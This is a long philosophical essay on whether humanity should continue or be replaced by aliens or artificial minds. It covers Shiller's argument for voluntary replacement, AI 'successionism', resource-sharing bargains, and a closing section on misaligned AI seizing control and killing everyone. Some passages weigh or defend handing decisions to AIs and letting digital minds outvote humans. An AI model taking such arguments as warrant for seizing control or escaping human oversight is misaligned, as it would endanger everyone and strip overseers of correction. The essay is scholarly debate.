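Loyalty to humanity is a reason for humans, so it may give the aliens no reason to keep us. McMahan makes a similar point about Martians when he discusses humans whose mental capacities are no greater than an animal's. One argument for giving these humans a higher status than animals is that humans are normally rational, and every member of a species has the status of its normal members. If this were true, Martians would have to respect that status too.

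McMahan tests the argument with a theological example. Suppose that all human beings are born sinful and deserve to go to hell, except for one woman whom God has inexplicably created without sin. It would be unjust to send her to hell merely because sin is normal for human beings. What is normal for a species therefore doesn't settle how we should treat each member.

He also considers the argument that these humans have a special relation to the rest of us. Martians are not part of that relation, so they would have to treat these humans specially only out of respect for the people who care about them, much as they should respect our pets.

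The aliens who want to remove us could therefore understand our loyalty and remain unmoved. But they would have a different reason not to kill us. McMahan thinks that our basic reasons not to kill someone come from that individual's characteristics and apply to everybody. Killing eight billion people would wrong each of them, whoever the killers were, so humans could resist without appealing to loyalty to their species.

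Williams never says how the aliens would remove us, and some of our resistance to them probably comes from imagining that they would kill us. Suppose they killed nobody and instead persuaded everyone alive to have no children, as in Parfit's case of the last generation. The objection to killing would no longer apply, and people who still wanted to resist would need a reason to want humanity itself to continue.

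Singer answers the question in a passage that Grau quotes. He would reject the tribal instinct and say, "I'm on the side that does what is right". But he thinks it far-fetched that a fair-minded and well-informed judge could find no alternative to removing us. Savulescu suggests that self-interest could make it rational to resist even if morality required us to submit. Elsewhere he allows that we might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line".

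Grau complains that the appeal to self-interest changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether people who believe in a universal morality could justify resistance on moral grounds. The complaint is fair, but a universal morality that forbids killing innocent people for the greater good could quite easily justify resistance.

We would also have good reason to distrust any visitors who told us that we were beyond reform, because human conquerors have often said the same about the people they conquered. Williams excludes this worry by supposing that the aliens really are fair and well informed. People who met them could never be sure of that, so what looks like loyalty to humanity might partly be good judgement.

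### A project that outsiders should respect

Other philosophers have tried to say what about humanity is worth being loyal to. *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* (Adams, 1989), a review of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, is the source of the shared human project that Bostrom borrowed. Adams proposes it as an alternative to judging possible futures by the quality of the lives in them. The project includes particular cultural traditions, with their accidental variety, and our hope that our grandchildren will have grandchildren of their own to care about. He compares our interest in the shape of human history to our interest in the shape of our own lives.

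Adams is therefore suspicious of comparing two outcomes without asking how one would turn into the other. In one of Parfit's puzzles, two populations know nothing of each other, and one is better off. If the worse-off population prospered while the better-off one died out, Adams would find it very hard to say whether this was a change for the better, because the dying out of either is so hard to evaluate. We would face the same difficulty if happier aliens replaced us. As Pugh and colleagues note, Adams suggested in 1979 that we can legitimately prefer humanity's continuation to its replacement by a more excellent species.

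The managers would trouble him too. They would keep every human alive but remove some of the traditions that make up the project.

Adams thinks we owe the project loyalty as well as the respect that even aliens should have for it. But respecting a project doesn't always require letting it continue. An alien might admire ours and still think that a much happier universe was worth more. Adams leaves for another occasion the question of why caring about the project is not optional. He mentions that Jonathan Bennett, who appeals to humanity's "great adventure" in much the same way, does not think we have a moral obligation to continue it.

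Samuel Scheffler starts from how much we already depend on humanity's survival. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks us to imagine learning that we will live out our lives in full, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after our deaths. Because the asteroid would also cut short the lives of people we love, he considers a second world in which everyone has become infertile, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. He expects many of our activities would seem pointless to us, including some whose benefits we would not have lived to see anyway. Because we live fairly contentedly knowing that we will die, he concludes that in some ways the survival of people we will never meet matters more to us than our own.

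This explains why the end of humanity would distress us, but it is a weaker objection to replacement. Mathematicians might be glad that someone would read their proofs, though cancer researchers would get little comfort from aliens who never had cancer. An alien could understand our attachment and be just as attached to its own species, but it would have no reason to become attached to ours.

### Keeping what already has value

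The most direct objection to replacement comes from G. A. Cohen, who defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable. Pugh and colleagues describe his example of a college that teaches only undergraduates. Some new professors want to admit doctoral students, because this would improve the undergraduates' education and so help the college to achieve its purpose. A professor who has been there for many years might have two reasons to object:

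- **Personal valuing.** The college is important to its members because of their relation to it. In the same way, a musician might keep the battered instrument she learned on, even if it has no great value in itself.
- **Particular valuing.** The college is a valuable thing that already exists, and even outsiders have some reason to preserve it. We might similarly refuse to alter St Paul's Cathedral even if the changes would make it more beautiful.

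Cohen applies both to humanity. He would not want genetic engineering to remove all our bad traits, such as envy, partly because those traits help make us the particular creatures we cherish.

Johann Frick argues along similar lines that humanity is valuable for its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities, and that anyone who recognizes this value should care whether humanity continues. As Mogensen observes, this view explains why many people want humanity to last indefinitely without wanting its population to be as large as possible. If the aliens had the same capacities to a higher degree, ours would no longer be unique. Frick could still reply, as Cohen would, that the existence of one valuable thing doesn't make another replaceable.

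An alien could not value humanity personally in Cohen's sense, because it has no special relation to us. But it could still value humanity as a particular valuable thing, just as people who have never been to London can hope that St Paul's survives.

Humanity may not deserve this treatment. Mogensen points out that Cohen wanted to conserve only things that are valuable on the whole, and that humans are capable of profound evil. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust it would no longer be a special tragedy if humankind ended, because the species had lost its worthy status. Humans have also caused mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians to go extinct over the past 500 years at least as fast as animals did in the five great mass extinctions. An alien who shared Cohen's bias might conclude that removing humans would preserve thousands of other species, but it would have to show that less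 drastic measures, such as restraining us, would not work.

Loyalty based on a shared history allows humanity to change. Pugh and colleagues compare the species to a person, who can change almost completely over a lifetime as long as each stage connects with the next. Humanity could similarly become very different over many generations without breaking its history. Cohen's bias probably allows less change. Mogensen suggests that people who want to conserve humanity for its existing value would naturally exclude descendants who had become radically alien. But sudden replacement by strangers would both break the shared history and destroy what Cohen wanted to keep.

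"Which side are you on?" suggests that the two sides will divide by species, except for a few human collaborators. But if Adams and Cohen are right, some of the reasons for keeping humanity also apply to the aliens, and fair-minded aliens would have to consider them before deciding to remove us. They might well disagree among themselves, and some could join the resisters.

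## A deliberate handover to conscious artificial minds

Unlike Williams's aliens, who arrive uninvited, artificial successors would exist only if we made them, so we can ask what the best ones would be like. Suppose that over the next few centuries people build artificial minds that are certainly conscious, whatever doubts we may have about real machines. They live well, love art and mathematics, and know our history. People gradually choose to stop having children, and in 2400 the last human dies of old age among artificial friends. Is anything of impartial value lost when she dies?

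On most views, very little would be lost if humanity deliberately handed over to conscious artificial minds. On the total view, nothing is lost if the successors' lives contain at least as much welfare as ours would have. On the person-affecting view, nothing is lost either, provided the last humans were content. Parfit's second group, who care about the highest achievements, can expect the achievements to continue, and so can Adams, who cares about the shared human project. The main exception is Cohen's bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, which gives even an outsider some reason to regret the end of humanity.

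But an ending that would be no great loss is not yet one we should aim for.

### Shiller's argument

The philosopher Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that we should aim for it. With its assumptions written out, his argument goes like this:

1. We will be able to make artificial minds that match ours in every morally relevant way we choose, including consciousness.
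2. We can leave out many of the traits that make human lives worse than they need be, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy. These minds would therefore live significantly better than we do.
3. Land, energy and raw materials are limited, and they would do more good supporting artificial lives than human ones.
4. If a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make the lives of later generations much better, we should make it, even if different individuals will exist as a result.
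5. Humanity could dwindle away in comfort, without force or suicide, so the cost to us would be low.
6. So once we can make such minds, we should bring about our own extinction and devote our resources to them.

Shiller leaves open whether we are obliged to replace ourselves, saying only that it would be the "good and decent thing for us to do as a species". He also says that nobody should be barred from having children. He accepts that some readers will treat the argument as a reductio, a proof that one of its assumptions must be false because it leads to a false conclusion.

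He defends the fourth premise by comparing it with a principle that most people accept, that we shouldn't benefit ourselves a little by doing far greater harm to future generations. Most people would apply this even to Parfit's cheap energy policy, even though its victims wouldn't have existed without it. One might reply that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them. Shiller answers that this distinction is hard to apply when our choices determine who will exist. Nobody in particular ends up better or worse off, so we can only compare a future with more well-being to a future with less. If we have to avoid the future with less, we seem to have some reason to prefer the one with more.

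This is Clare's choice on a larger scale, and anyone who thinks she should wait for the child who will live to eighty should find the argument somewhat persuasive. But the third premise mixes two ways of doing more good. The same resources might support ten billion artificial minds who each live better than a human would, which is like Clare's choice. Or they might support a trillion minds who live no better than we do, in which case all the gain comes from extra lives. Someone who doesn't think extra good lives improve an outcome has no reason to let these minds replace us.

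Shiller thinks it will probably be easier to build good minds from scratch than to improve humans, whose bodies and brains did not evolve to be easy to repair. Humans also need a lot of resources. We have turned a large part of the Earth's surface into farmland, and minds that need no food could do much more with the same resources.

### Moravec, Sutton and Faggella

Others had welcomed artificial successors long before Shiller, though usually for different reasons. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that machines would reason like humans by about 2040. He wrote that humanity would then have produced a "worthy successor" or transformed itself into something quite new, depending on one's point of view. In *Robot* (1999) he called such machines "children of our minds".

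Moravec imagined people staying on Earth alongside their robot successors and living on taxes paid by automated companies, in what he called "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race". Anyone who wanted to become much more than human would have to give up their vote and their income and leave for space, with enough money to set up a home there. Robots on Earth would have no vote. Moravec had few qualms about this, since their builders could make them enjoy serving us. If the robots were conscious and their welfare counted as much as ours, most of us would want to think harder about this arrangement.

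Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI systems by reward), argues that succession is inevitable. He gave his argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in four steps. First, no government or organization can impose a single view of how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Third, they won't stop at human-level intelligence. Fourth, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

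Even if all four steps are right, they show only who will hold power, and Sutton allows that this might be augmented humans. They don't imply that ordinary humans will die out, or that anyone should be pleased with the outcome. In his talk *The future of AI* (2026), Sutton described AI as "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and said that we should therefore embrace it with courage and pride. But few people embrace death because it has so far been inevitable, so inevitability alone doesn't seem to be a good reason to embrace AI.

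In the interview, Sutton also asks us to "take the point of view of the universe". Sidgwick used almost the same words to mean that everyone's good counts equally, but Sutton is describing a progression from dust to stars, then to life, then to things that someone has designed, and a designed universe could still be miserable. Sutton says we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring and be proud of them, or to be horrified. Patel replies that kinship isn't enough, because we would worry about handing power to a generation of Nazis even though they would be human.

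The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella uses Moravec's phrase for a series of interviews about "the kinds of posthuman intelligences that deserve to steer the future beyond humanity", as he puts it in *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*. Sutton was his guest for *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. Faggella counts a successor as worthy if you would gladly prefer that it, rather than humanity, determine the future path of life. A person could have that preference and still want humans to exist in a billion years.

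### Whether everyone would agree

In the favourable case nobody dies early and everyone chooses freely. A handover that fails either condition is much harder to defend. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), imagines that we detect an alien fleet on its way to kill us and take the Earth. The aliens are conscious, more advanced than we are, and have hopes and dreams. He thinks almost everyone would still fight them, and that this wouldn't be prejudice, just as it wasn't racist for Native Americans to resist English colonists. In his view, rights to life, liberty and property matter more here than which side is superior. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if the AI didn't want to replace us by force.

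Shiller rules out force, so this is no objection to his version, but without force his version would be very hard to carry out. If 99% of people stopped having children and the remaining 1%, about 80 million, grew by 1% a year, there would be eight billion humans again in about 460 years. Voluntary extinction would need practically everyone in every generation to agree, and a single community that kept having children could prevent it. A government that wanted to complete the process would eventually have to stop people from having children, which Shiller says it shouldn't do.

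Social pressure can also undermine consent without any law. A commenter on Nina Panickssery's *Why I am not a successionist* worries that most people might come to regard having an unenhanced child as a form of child abuse. Parents who still wanted one would be legally free to have one but under great pressure not to. On the other hand, people might make the change individually, for their own reasons. In the discussion of *Alignment and succession*, a commenter imagines someone who finds their AI companion so compassionate and poetic that they would rather have it as a descendant than have biological children. If everyone came to feel this way without pressure or deception, it is hard to see whose rights would have been violated.

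But somebody first has to build the successors, and a few companies could do so without asking the other eight billion of us. Sutton says that change should be voluntary, but he also remarks that most people have never had much say over who controls nuclear weapons or nation states. This is true, but most people would object to having so little say over nuclear weapons.

### Acting on a theory that may be wrong

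Even if everyone consented to a handover, it could still be a bad decision, because they might all share a mistaken theory of value. Philosophers have not settled how to count extra lives, and a handover could permanently commit the future to one disputed answer.

On *critical-level* views, adding a life makes an outcome better only if that life's welfare is above a certain level, and a life below the level makes it worse even if it is worth living. Suppose the level is 3, and compare three futures that use the same resources:

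| Future | Value on the total view | Value with a critical level of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion humans at welfare 8 | 80 billion | 50 billion |
| 10 billion artificial minds at welfare 12 | 120 billion | 90 billion |
| 1 trillion artificial minds at welfare 2 | 2 trillion | −1 trillion |

The trillion minds are by far the best future on the total view, but much worse than an empty universe with a critical level of 3. Ten billion very happy minds are better than ten billion humans on both views, so a handover is much less of a gamble if the successors are individually better off and not just more numerous.

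In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider what to do if we are unsure about such questions. Some ways of handling this uncertainty imply that we should spend everything on new minds, even if we think this is probably not the best use of resources, because the possible gain is so large. Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible that we should set aside at least some resources for existing humans, even if we think it would probably be better not to.

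Haste is even harder to justify because we could not reverse the handover ourselves. If the future might last a billion years, waiting a thousand years to check our reasoning would use up a millionth of it. If we turned out to have been wrong, successors who had kept human embryos could in principle bring our species back, but only they could decide to do so.

### What might be missing without us

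Shiller considers the suggestion that a universe of happy artificial minds would lack the depth that imperfections give human lives. Success may mean more to people who could have failed, and a life in which we could have whatever we wanted might be pleasant but empty. He replies that we can give artificial minds limits too, and choose the limits that make their lives go best. It would be a great coincidence if the human lifespan, or our tendency to get cancer, were ideal. Even if solvency means more to people who have struggled with money, we don't teach our children to manage it badly for that reason.

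Shiller gives a similar answer to people who value variety. A planet of identical minds would lack something, however happy they were, but humans differ only within fairly narrow limits, and designed minds could differ far more. We have also destroyed much natural variety, some of which might recover if we returned land to nature. He adds that it may be unfair to create people who are worse off merely to make the world more varied.

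These replies work well against someone who wants as much variety as possible, but less well against someone who values a particular thing. If a library loses the only copy of a poem in a fire, it can buy a thousand other poems and have more than before, but it will still lack the one it lost. Shiller asks what in us could not be replaced, suggests naturalness as an obvious candidate, and dismisses it as ad hoc. Cohen would say that humanity is worth keeping because it is valuable and already exists, whether or not it is natural.

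Shiller ends by allowing that we could keep "a token number of human beings" in small communities for the sake of diversity. This would save the species but not much of its civilization. People speak about seven thousand languages, for example, and a few villages could hardly keep them all in everyday use. Still, humanity would not be extinct, so with this concession the paper argues for far fewer humans rather than for our extinction.

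The last humans might also find a handover easier to bear than Scheffler's infertile world, in which nobody comes after them. John Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that creating such offspring could give our lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. This would probably comfort a mathematician, whose work the new minds could continue, more than someone who had hoped for grandchildren.

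### Leaving humans a small share

Shiller's third premise is about scarcity, and it looks very different once we include space. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

- (A) humans get all the resources;
- (B) digital minds get all the resources;
- (C) digital minds get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

They mean digital minds that turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than humans can, because they are cheap to run, run fast, or can feel more happiness than any human. For a total utilitarian, C is about 99.99% as good as B. From an ordinary human point of view, they suggest, C may be more than 90% as good as A, because digital minds would make everyone astronomically rich. Both sides should therefore be willing to give up some chance of getting everything for a better chance of C.

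Bostrom estimates that the accessible universe could hold 10^32 human lives or 10^52 digital ones, which gives a sense of what such shares would mean. On his assumptions, the Sun could power 10^25 digital minds at once, and the Earth receives slightly under one part in two billion of its light.

| What humans keep | Share of all accessible resources | Human lives it could support | Digital lives given up |
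|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% of everything | 10^-4 | 10^28 | 10^48 |
| The solar system, with people living only on Earth | 5 × 10^-20 | 10^16 | 5 × 10^32 |
| Earth and the sunlight that reaches it, for a billion years | 5 × 10^-30 | 10^16 | 5 × 10^22 |

0.01% of the accessible universe could support a trillion times as many human lives as Earth could in a billion years. Even the smallest share would be enough for every future Parfit had in mind when he compared his two wars.

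A strict total utilitarian will look at the last column, because on the total view the amount of value lost matters, not the percentage. Letting humans keep just the Earth would mean forgoing about five million digital lives for every human one, and even a smaller share would lose some value. Shulman and Bostrom say that if digital minds of this kind already existed, a simple utilitarian would have to transfer everything to them and let humanity perish once we were no longer useful.

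But a utilitarian also has to consider how likely each policy is to succeed. Suppose an attempt to take everything for digital minds has a 50% chance of ending well, because humans would resist it. Policy C gives up 0.01% of the prize, so it is better in expectation if its chance of ending well is above 50.005%. A promise to leave humans alive and rich would very likely improve the odds by more than 0.005 percentage points.

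Making sure the arrangement lasts is harder. A year of life for a digital mind might cost no more than a day for a human. If both had an equal claim to a basic income and digital minds could copy themselves freely, the payment would soon fall below what a human needs to survive. Digital minds would also outvote humans in every election. Protecting humans would mean treating them as a privileged minority or restricting how fast digital minds reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom point out that we would probably accept limits on our own reproduction if we could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste. They also suggest making sure that most digital minds live well and want to uphold the agreement. This may be enough in the favourable case, where the successors are decent, but it would have to keep working for a very long time.

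### Nearby space and distant space

Dividing the universe by distance might make the bargain easier to keep. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) proposes that current human values govern the space around us while AIs use distant regions to produce as much value as possible. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger who wrote the essay while visiting the research organization Forethought, thinks this would suit nearly everybody. People with ordinary values care mostly about what happens on or near Earth, and nearly all of the universe's resources are elsewhere.

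A commenter on Panickssery's post makes the same suggestion but specifies a border. "Mundane Mandy", who wants her friends and family to flourish in their biological bodies, gets everything within a billion light years, and "Galaxy-brain Gavin", who adds up value impartially, gets the rest. Another commenter thinks we could reach only about ten billion light years. If so, and if we ignore the expansion of the universe, Mandy's region is a thousandth of the reachable volume. That is ten times the human share in Shulman and Bostrom's example, and far more than Mandy would probably need.

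This works for people who mainly want to be left alone, but not for people who object to what happens on the other side of the border. Another commenter on Panickssery's post argues that filling one part of the universe with vegans won't satisfy anyone who objects to factory farms in another. Bentham's Bulldog similarly admits that most people might be horrified if the best use of distant space turned out to be an enormous population with lives barely worth living.

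### Handing over decisions without dying out

Humanity can have either control of the world or long-term survival without the other. Parfit's thousand-year people keep control of the world until the last of them dies. Under Bentham's Bulldog's proposal, humanity could survive for another billion years without making most of the important decisions.

The case for giving up those decisions is that AIs could eventually be more virtuous, more intelligent and much faster than any human government. Bentham's Bulldog also thinks that nearly every society has committed terrible wrongs without noticing, and that ours probably has too. If so, a future under human control could repeat our mistakes across whole galaxies, for example by neglecting the suffering of digital minds. The essay includes a guess that a future not guided by moral reflection would have less than a tenth of the value of a good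 compromise between moral theories, which would itself have less than a tenth of the value of the best future. By that guess, the unguided future would lose more than 99% of the best future's value.

Before any handover, Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims, are good at philosophy, hold coherent but revisable values, and have already made good decisions when less was at stake. Ideally, humans would also have a legal process for taking back control. The handover could happen by granting political rights to digital minds, which would then outvote us because there were so many of them.

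The essay argues against humans keeping a veto by noting that a beginner with a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would not improve his play. But we know Carlsen is the better player because he keeps winning, and ethics has no comparable test. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans, but philosophers themselves disagree about population ethics. An AI that reached a startling moral conclusion might be wiser than the philosophers or might simply be wrong, and we couldn't tell which by surveying them. This is a good reason to want the legal process for taking control back, which only works if there are still humans to use it.

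Humans can also hand over control gradually. Bentham's Bulldog suggests giving AIs more control as we become more confident that they share our aims. Someone might let AIs drive cars but never govern, or let them do both, and in either case hope that humans last forever.

### The quarrel over "AI successionism"

People now argue publicly about whether artificial minds should replace humans, a dispute that began among those who build and fund AI. Alexander recounts that at a birthday party in 2015, Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, and Musk replied that he was pro-human. Alexander can imagine taking either side. He would be fairly content with cyborgs and robots who set off to settle the galaxy, remember us fondly and make art we can't understand, but not with an unconscious machine that turns everything into paperclips.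 He also thinks it would matter whether the successors were distinct individuals or something more like a hive mind, which the favourable case leaves open.

By 2025 supporters of the idea were holding social events. Futurism's *Perchance to Dream* describes one that Faggella held at a $30 million mansion in San Francisco to discuss the "posthuman transition". Faggella said that the big AI laboratories know their work is likely to end humanity but have no incentive to talk about it. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, the journalist Sigal Samuel called for a new humanism before "AI successionists" win. She defined them as people who regard AI as our rightful heir and think we should hand the world over to it, even if we go extinct as a result. The statistician Olle Häggström also wrote about the movement in his newsletter.

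Panickssery opposes such a handover because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She wouldn't have her relatives sterilized to make room for smarter and kinder strangers. This is close to Williams's appeal to loyalty. She doesn't claim that humans are worth more, and she agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that requires "biological meat-humans". She could accept very gradual change, as long as each generation endorsed the next and came from it. She contrasts this with a story in which chimpanzees breed llamas for meat, until the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees and take over. One commenter answers that he also has a hardwired preference for hurting people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. That is a fair reply if the preference is defended as hardwired, but it doesn't show that preferring one's family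 is anything like wanting to hurt people.

Torres (2026) criticizes the label itself in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*. Torres thinks it hides a larger group, who reject autonomous machines as heirs but want posthumans to take over from our species. These would be transformed versions of us, perhaps people who had uploaded their minds to computers. Torres's examples include the heads of two leading AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI has argued that we will survive superintelligence only by merging with machines, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that digital human minds might one day help humanity to "transcend its physical limitations", though he adds that they carry risks.

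Torres separates a *coexistence view*, on which posthumans and ordinary humans live side by side, from a *replacement view*, on which ordinary humans disappear. Torres is right that humans would be extinct, in the biological sense, in a world inhabited only by uploaded minds, however human those minds feel. Moravec's phrase about a successor or a transformed humanity had already covered both possibilities in 1993. Torres is less fair in treating people who hope for uploading as though they favoured the end of our species. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say so in public, and relies on a prediction that posthumans would see no reason to keep useless people who take up resources. That prediction may be correct, but keeping us would take almost none of their resources, and many people look after things that are of no use to them.

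Alexander doubts that merging with machines would work. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a human and a computer together could beat a computer alone, but now the human adds nothing. If minds follow the same pattern, the posthumans Torres describes would soon fall behind purely artificial ones, and the difference between the two groups of enthusiasts would matter less than either group thinks.

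Both sides guess at what other people want. One commenter on Panickssery's post thinks it highly likely that most people would prefer AI not to replace humanity in the foreseeable future. Another suspects that no outcome would please more than half of the population, and neither cites a survey. Faggella seems to agree with the first commenter. Samuel reports that when the former congressman Brad Carson told a symposium on worthy successors at the New York Academy of Sciences that he wanted AI to be a tool, Faggella told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

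Existing polls about extinction don't settle the matter. Coleman and colleagues found that Americans' main reasons for thinking extinction bad included lost progress and the pain of the people who would die. In the favourable case, nobody dies in pain and the successors continue our progress. Some respondents would presumably change their answer if they knew this, and others would find that these had never been their real reasons.

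## A takeover by AI that does not share human values

Many AI researchers worry that *misaligned AI* might seize control of the world and kill everyone if it became powerful enough. AI is misaligned if its goals differ from those its makers or humanity would want it to have. Such a takeover would be a much worse way for artificial minds to replace us than a voluntary handover, in which people choose successors they admire and nobody dies early.

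Unlike an asteroid that killed everyone, an AI that took over might settle other star systems, and the minds it created could eventually outnumber all the humans who would ever have lived. This complicates the usual case for preventing extinction, which *Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill, 2025) sets out. Preventing extinction makes it more likely that our part of the universe will contain any civilization at all, so to think this valuable, we need only believe that such a civilization would be good in expectation. An AI takeover would leave a civilization in place, so to think it would be bad for the far future, we also have to believe that humans would do better than the AI.

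Let V be the value of the future if humans stay in control, and s the value of the AI's future as a fraction of V. Suppose that both disasters kill all eight billion people now alive, and that nobody else would use the resources we left behind. The further losses are then:

- an asteroid that ends all life: V
- a takeover: V(1 − s)

If the AI fills space with machinery that feels nothing, s is 0 and the takeover is as bad as the asteroid. If s is 0.99, the takeover destroys 1% as much future value. With V at Bostrom's conservative figure of 10^16 lives, that is still 10^14 lives. The value of s could also be above 1, or below 0 if the AI created more suffering than happiness.

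### Why the two futures might be equally good

Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, have long treated misaligned AI as one of the greatest threats to the future. But some now argue that *alignment*, the work of making AI share human goals, may be roughly neutral for the far future on the total view.

The total view adds up welfare without favouring human tastes. A man who wants a luxury watch and an AI that wants to make paperclips both have rather arbitrary desires. If both are conscious and feel satisfied when they succeed, a total utilitarian has no reason to prefer the man's satisfaction. Replacing an AI that enjoys its own pursuits with one that serves human goals therefore would not obviously increase total welfare.

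The argument assumes that the AI would be conscious, which its defenders think is quite likely whether or not it is aligned. They point to octopuses, which many people believe are conscious. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a very simple worm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness seems to have evolved at least twice, in very different brains. Many theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information rather than by what it is made of. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that a mind is conscious of information when it makes that information available to many of its parts at once, which a machine could presumably do.

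Misaligned AI also might not have bizarre goals. Today's AI systems learn from a huge amount of human writing, which is full of ideas about what is worth having. An AI with somewhat different values from ours might still care about pleasure, friendship or knowledge.

Humans are not trying very hard to maximize welfare. Few people are total utilitarians, and birth rates are falling around the world. People do deliberately breed huge numbers of conscious animals, but mostly for food. Most people would also rather preserve a wilderness than cover it with computers running happy minds. If humans kept control of advanced AI, they might use most of what it produced to enrich themselves and their families, and ten billion people living in great luxury could well have less total welfare than a trillion moderately contented AIs.

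These points are reasonable, but they mainly show that we don't know which future would be better. The two could still differ in expected value. Suppose the AI's future has a 50% chance of being worthless and a 50% chance of being 20% better than ours. Each future is then equally likely to be the better one, but s is 0.6 on average, so a takeover loses 40% of V in expectation.

### People alive now and the human species

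Even if alignment made no difference to the far future, it would matter enormously to people alive today, nearly all of whom want to go on living. An AI that shared human preferences would have a strong reason to protect them. Defenders of the neutrality argument accept this and regard everyone's death as a terrible tragedy, denying only that it would be as bad as an asteroid impact that left no intelligent life in the universe.

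They are much less convinced that we should delay advanced AI to make it safer. AI might cure many diseases, perhaps even ageing, and people who died during the delay would miss out. The economist Chad Jones has modelled a trade-off of this kind. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's welfare, the wealth that AI might bring could justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. If welfare levels off as people get richer, the acceptable risk in his models is far smaller, because even infinite wealth would add only a limited amount to welfare. Large risks become acceptable again if AI also greatly reduces deaths from other causes, since extra years of life don't lose value as quickly as extra income does.

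Suppose that we could reduce the risk of extinction from AI by one percentage point, but only by delaying a cure for ageing by 100 years. The reduction would save 80 million of the people now alive, in expectation, while the delay would deprive billions of people of the chance of a much longer life. Anyone who cares only about people alive now should probably reject the delay. A total utilitarian who thinks that s is close to 1 also has little reason to accept it, since a takeover would hardly affect the value of the far future. Defenders of the neutrality argument suspect that many people who would still accept the delay value the human species itself, not only the people in it. They call this speciesist, because it rules out in advance that an AI civilization could be equally valuable.

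The charge is fair against someone who thinks welfare counts for more simply because it is human. But a person could also accept the delay because they think s is well below 1. If V is 10^16 lives and s is 0.5, reducing the risk of a takeover by one percentage point saves 5 × 10^13 lives in expectation, thousands of times the number of people now alive. Someone else could agree that the AI's future would be just as good from an impartial view and still have a partial reason to want humanity to continue.

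### Children and companies

Our artificial successors may resemble a company as much as they resemble children, since we build most AI to do useful work. People who expect to be happy for these successors often think of them as children who will develop strange tastes but still make some kind of art. An AI civilization might instead be like a fully automated soft-drinks manufacturer that spread across the galaxy and kept maximizing some version of its profits long after its last customer had died. Something valuable might happen there, but we have no particular reason to expect it. Bentham's Bulldog, who wants us to eventually hand most important decisions to AI, also worries about profit-maximizing AIs with no moral aims taking control of most of the world's resources.

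The soft-drinks civilization might be conscious and even happy, which would give us reason to treat it decently but not to put it in charge. A cruel man's pain also matters, but that is no reason to let him run a country. For the far future, the AI's goals probably matter much more than its feelings, because its goals would determine what happens around billions of other stars. People could easily confuse the two if companies learn to build AI that seems more human than humans do. Anyone who objected to giving such an AI power would look heartless, whether or not it had any feelings.

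Learning from human writing makes an AI more likely to understand our values, but it could understand them without sharing them. The takeover would also be evidence of what the AI cared about. An AI that killed eight billion people who wanted to live, when it could have left them one planet and given up almost nothing, presumably had little concern for anyone who couldn't threaten it. It might still look after its own kind, as many human conquerors have, so its future wouldn't necessarily be worthless. But such an AI seems less likely to create good lives for the sake of other beings.

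### How a small share of resources could produce most of the value

The argument for neutrality focuses heavily on what humans and AIs ordinarily consume. In a debate among effective altruists, critics replied that nearly all the value in either future would come from agents who were deliberately trying to create it. Ordinary economic activity has other aims, so it probably produces far less welfare per unit of energy than someone could produce by trying.

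Suppose that humans control 100 units of resources. They spend 95 on ordinary purposes, which yield 1 unit of welfare each, and 5 on creating the best lives they can, which yield 1,000 each:

(95 × 1) + (5 × 1,000) = 5,095

The 5% of resources that people use deliberately produces 98% of the value, so it hardly matters how they use the rest. The table shows how an AI civilization with the same resources would compare.

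| Units the AI civilization spends on creating good lives | Welfare from each of those units | Total welfare | Value relative to the human future (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | about 600 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,095 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,090 | 1.98 |
| 50 | 10 | 550 | 0.11 |

An AI civilization that behaved exactly like ours in its ordinary activities would be worth a fiftieth as much as ours if none of its members tried to create good lives. It would be worth nearly twice as much as ours if it used a tenth of its resources to create them.

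In the last row, the AIs devote half of their resources to creating lives they consider excellent, but they have the wrong theory of what makes an outcome good. Well-meaning humans could easily make the same mistake. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that the world that is best on a critical-level view might achieve only about 1% of the value possible on the total view, if the total view favours an enormous number of lives that are barely worth living.

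The arithmetic does not itself favour humans, and the factor of 1,000 is made up. If deliberate effort only doubled the welfare from each unit, the human total would be 105, and an AI civilization that made no such effort would have 95% of that. Defenders of neutrality also point out that selfish happiness counts as much as any other kind. An AI that used its resources to give itself intense bliss would add as much welfare as a philanthropist who gave the same bliss to somebody else. Critics answer that selfish agents have no reason to create more beings, and that ten billion people, however happy, would produce far less welfare than a galaxy's resources could. That seems right about humans, but a selfish AI might be willing to fill the galaxy with copies of itself.

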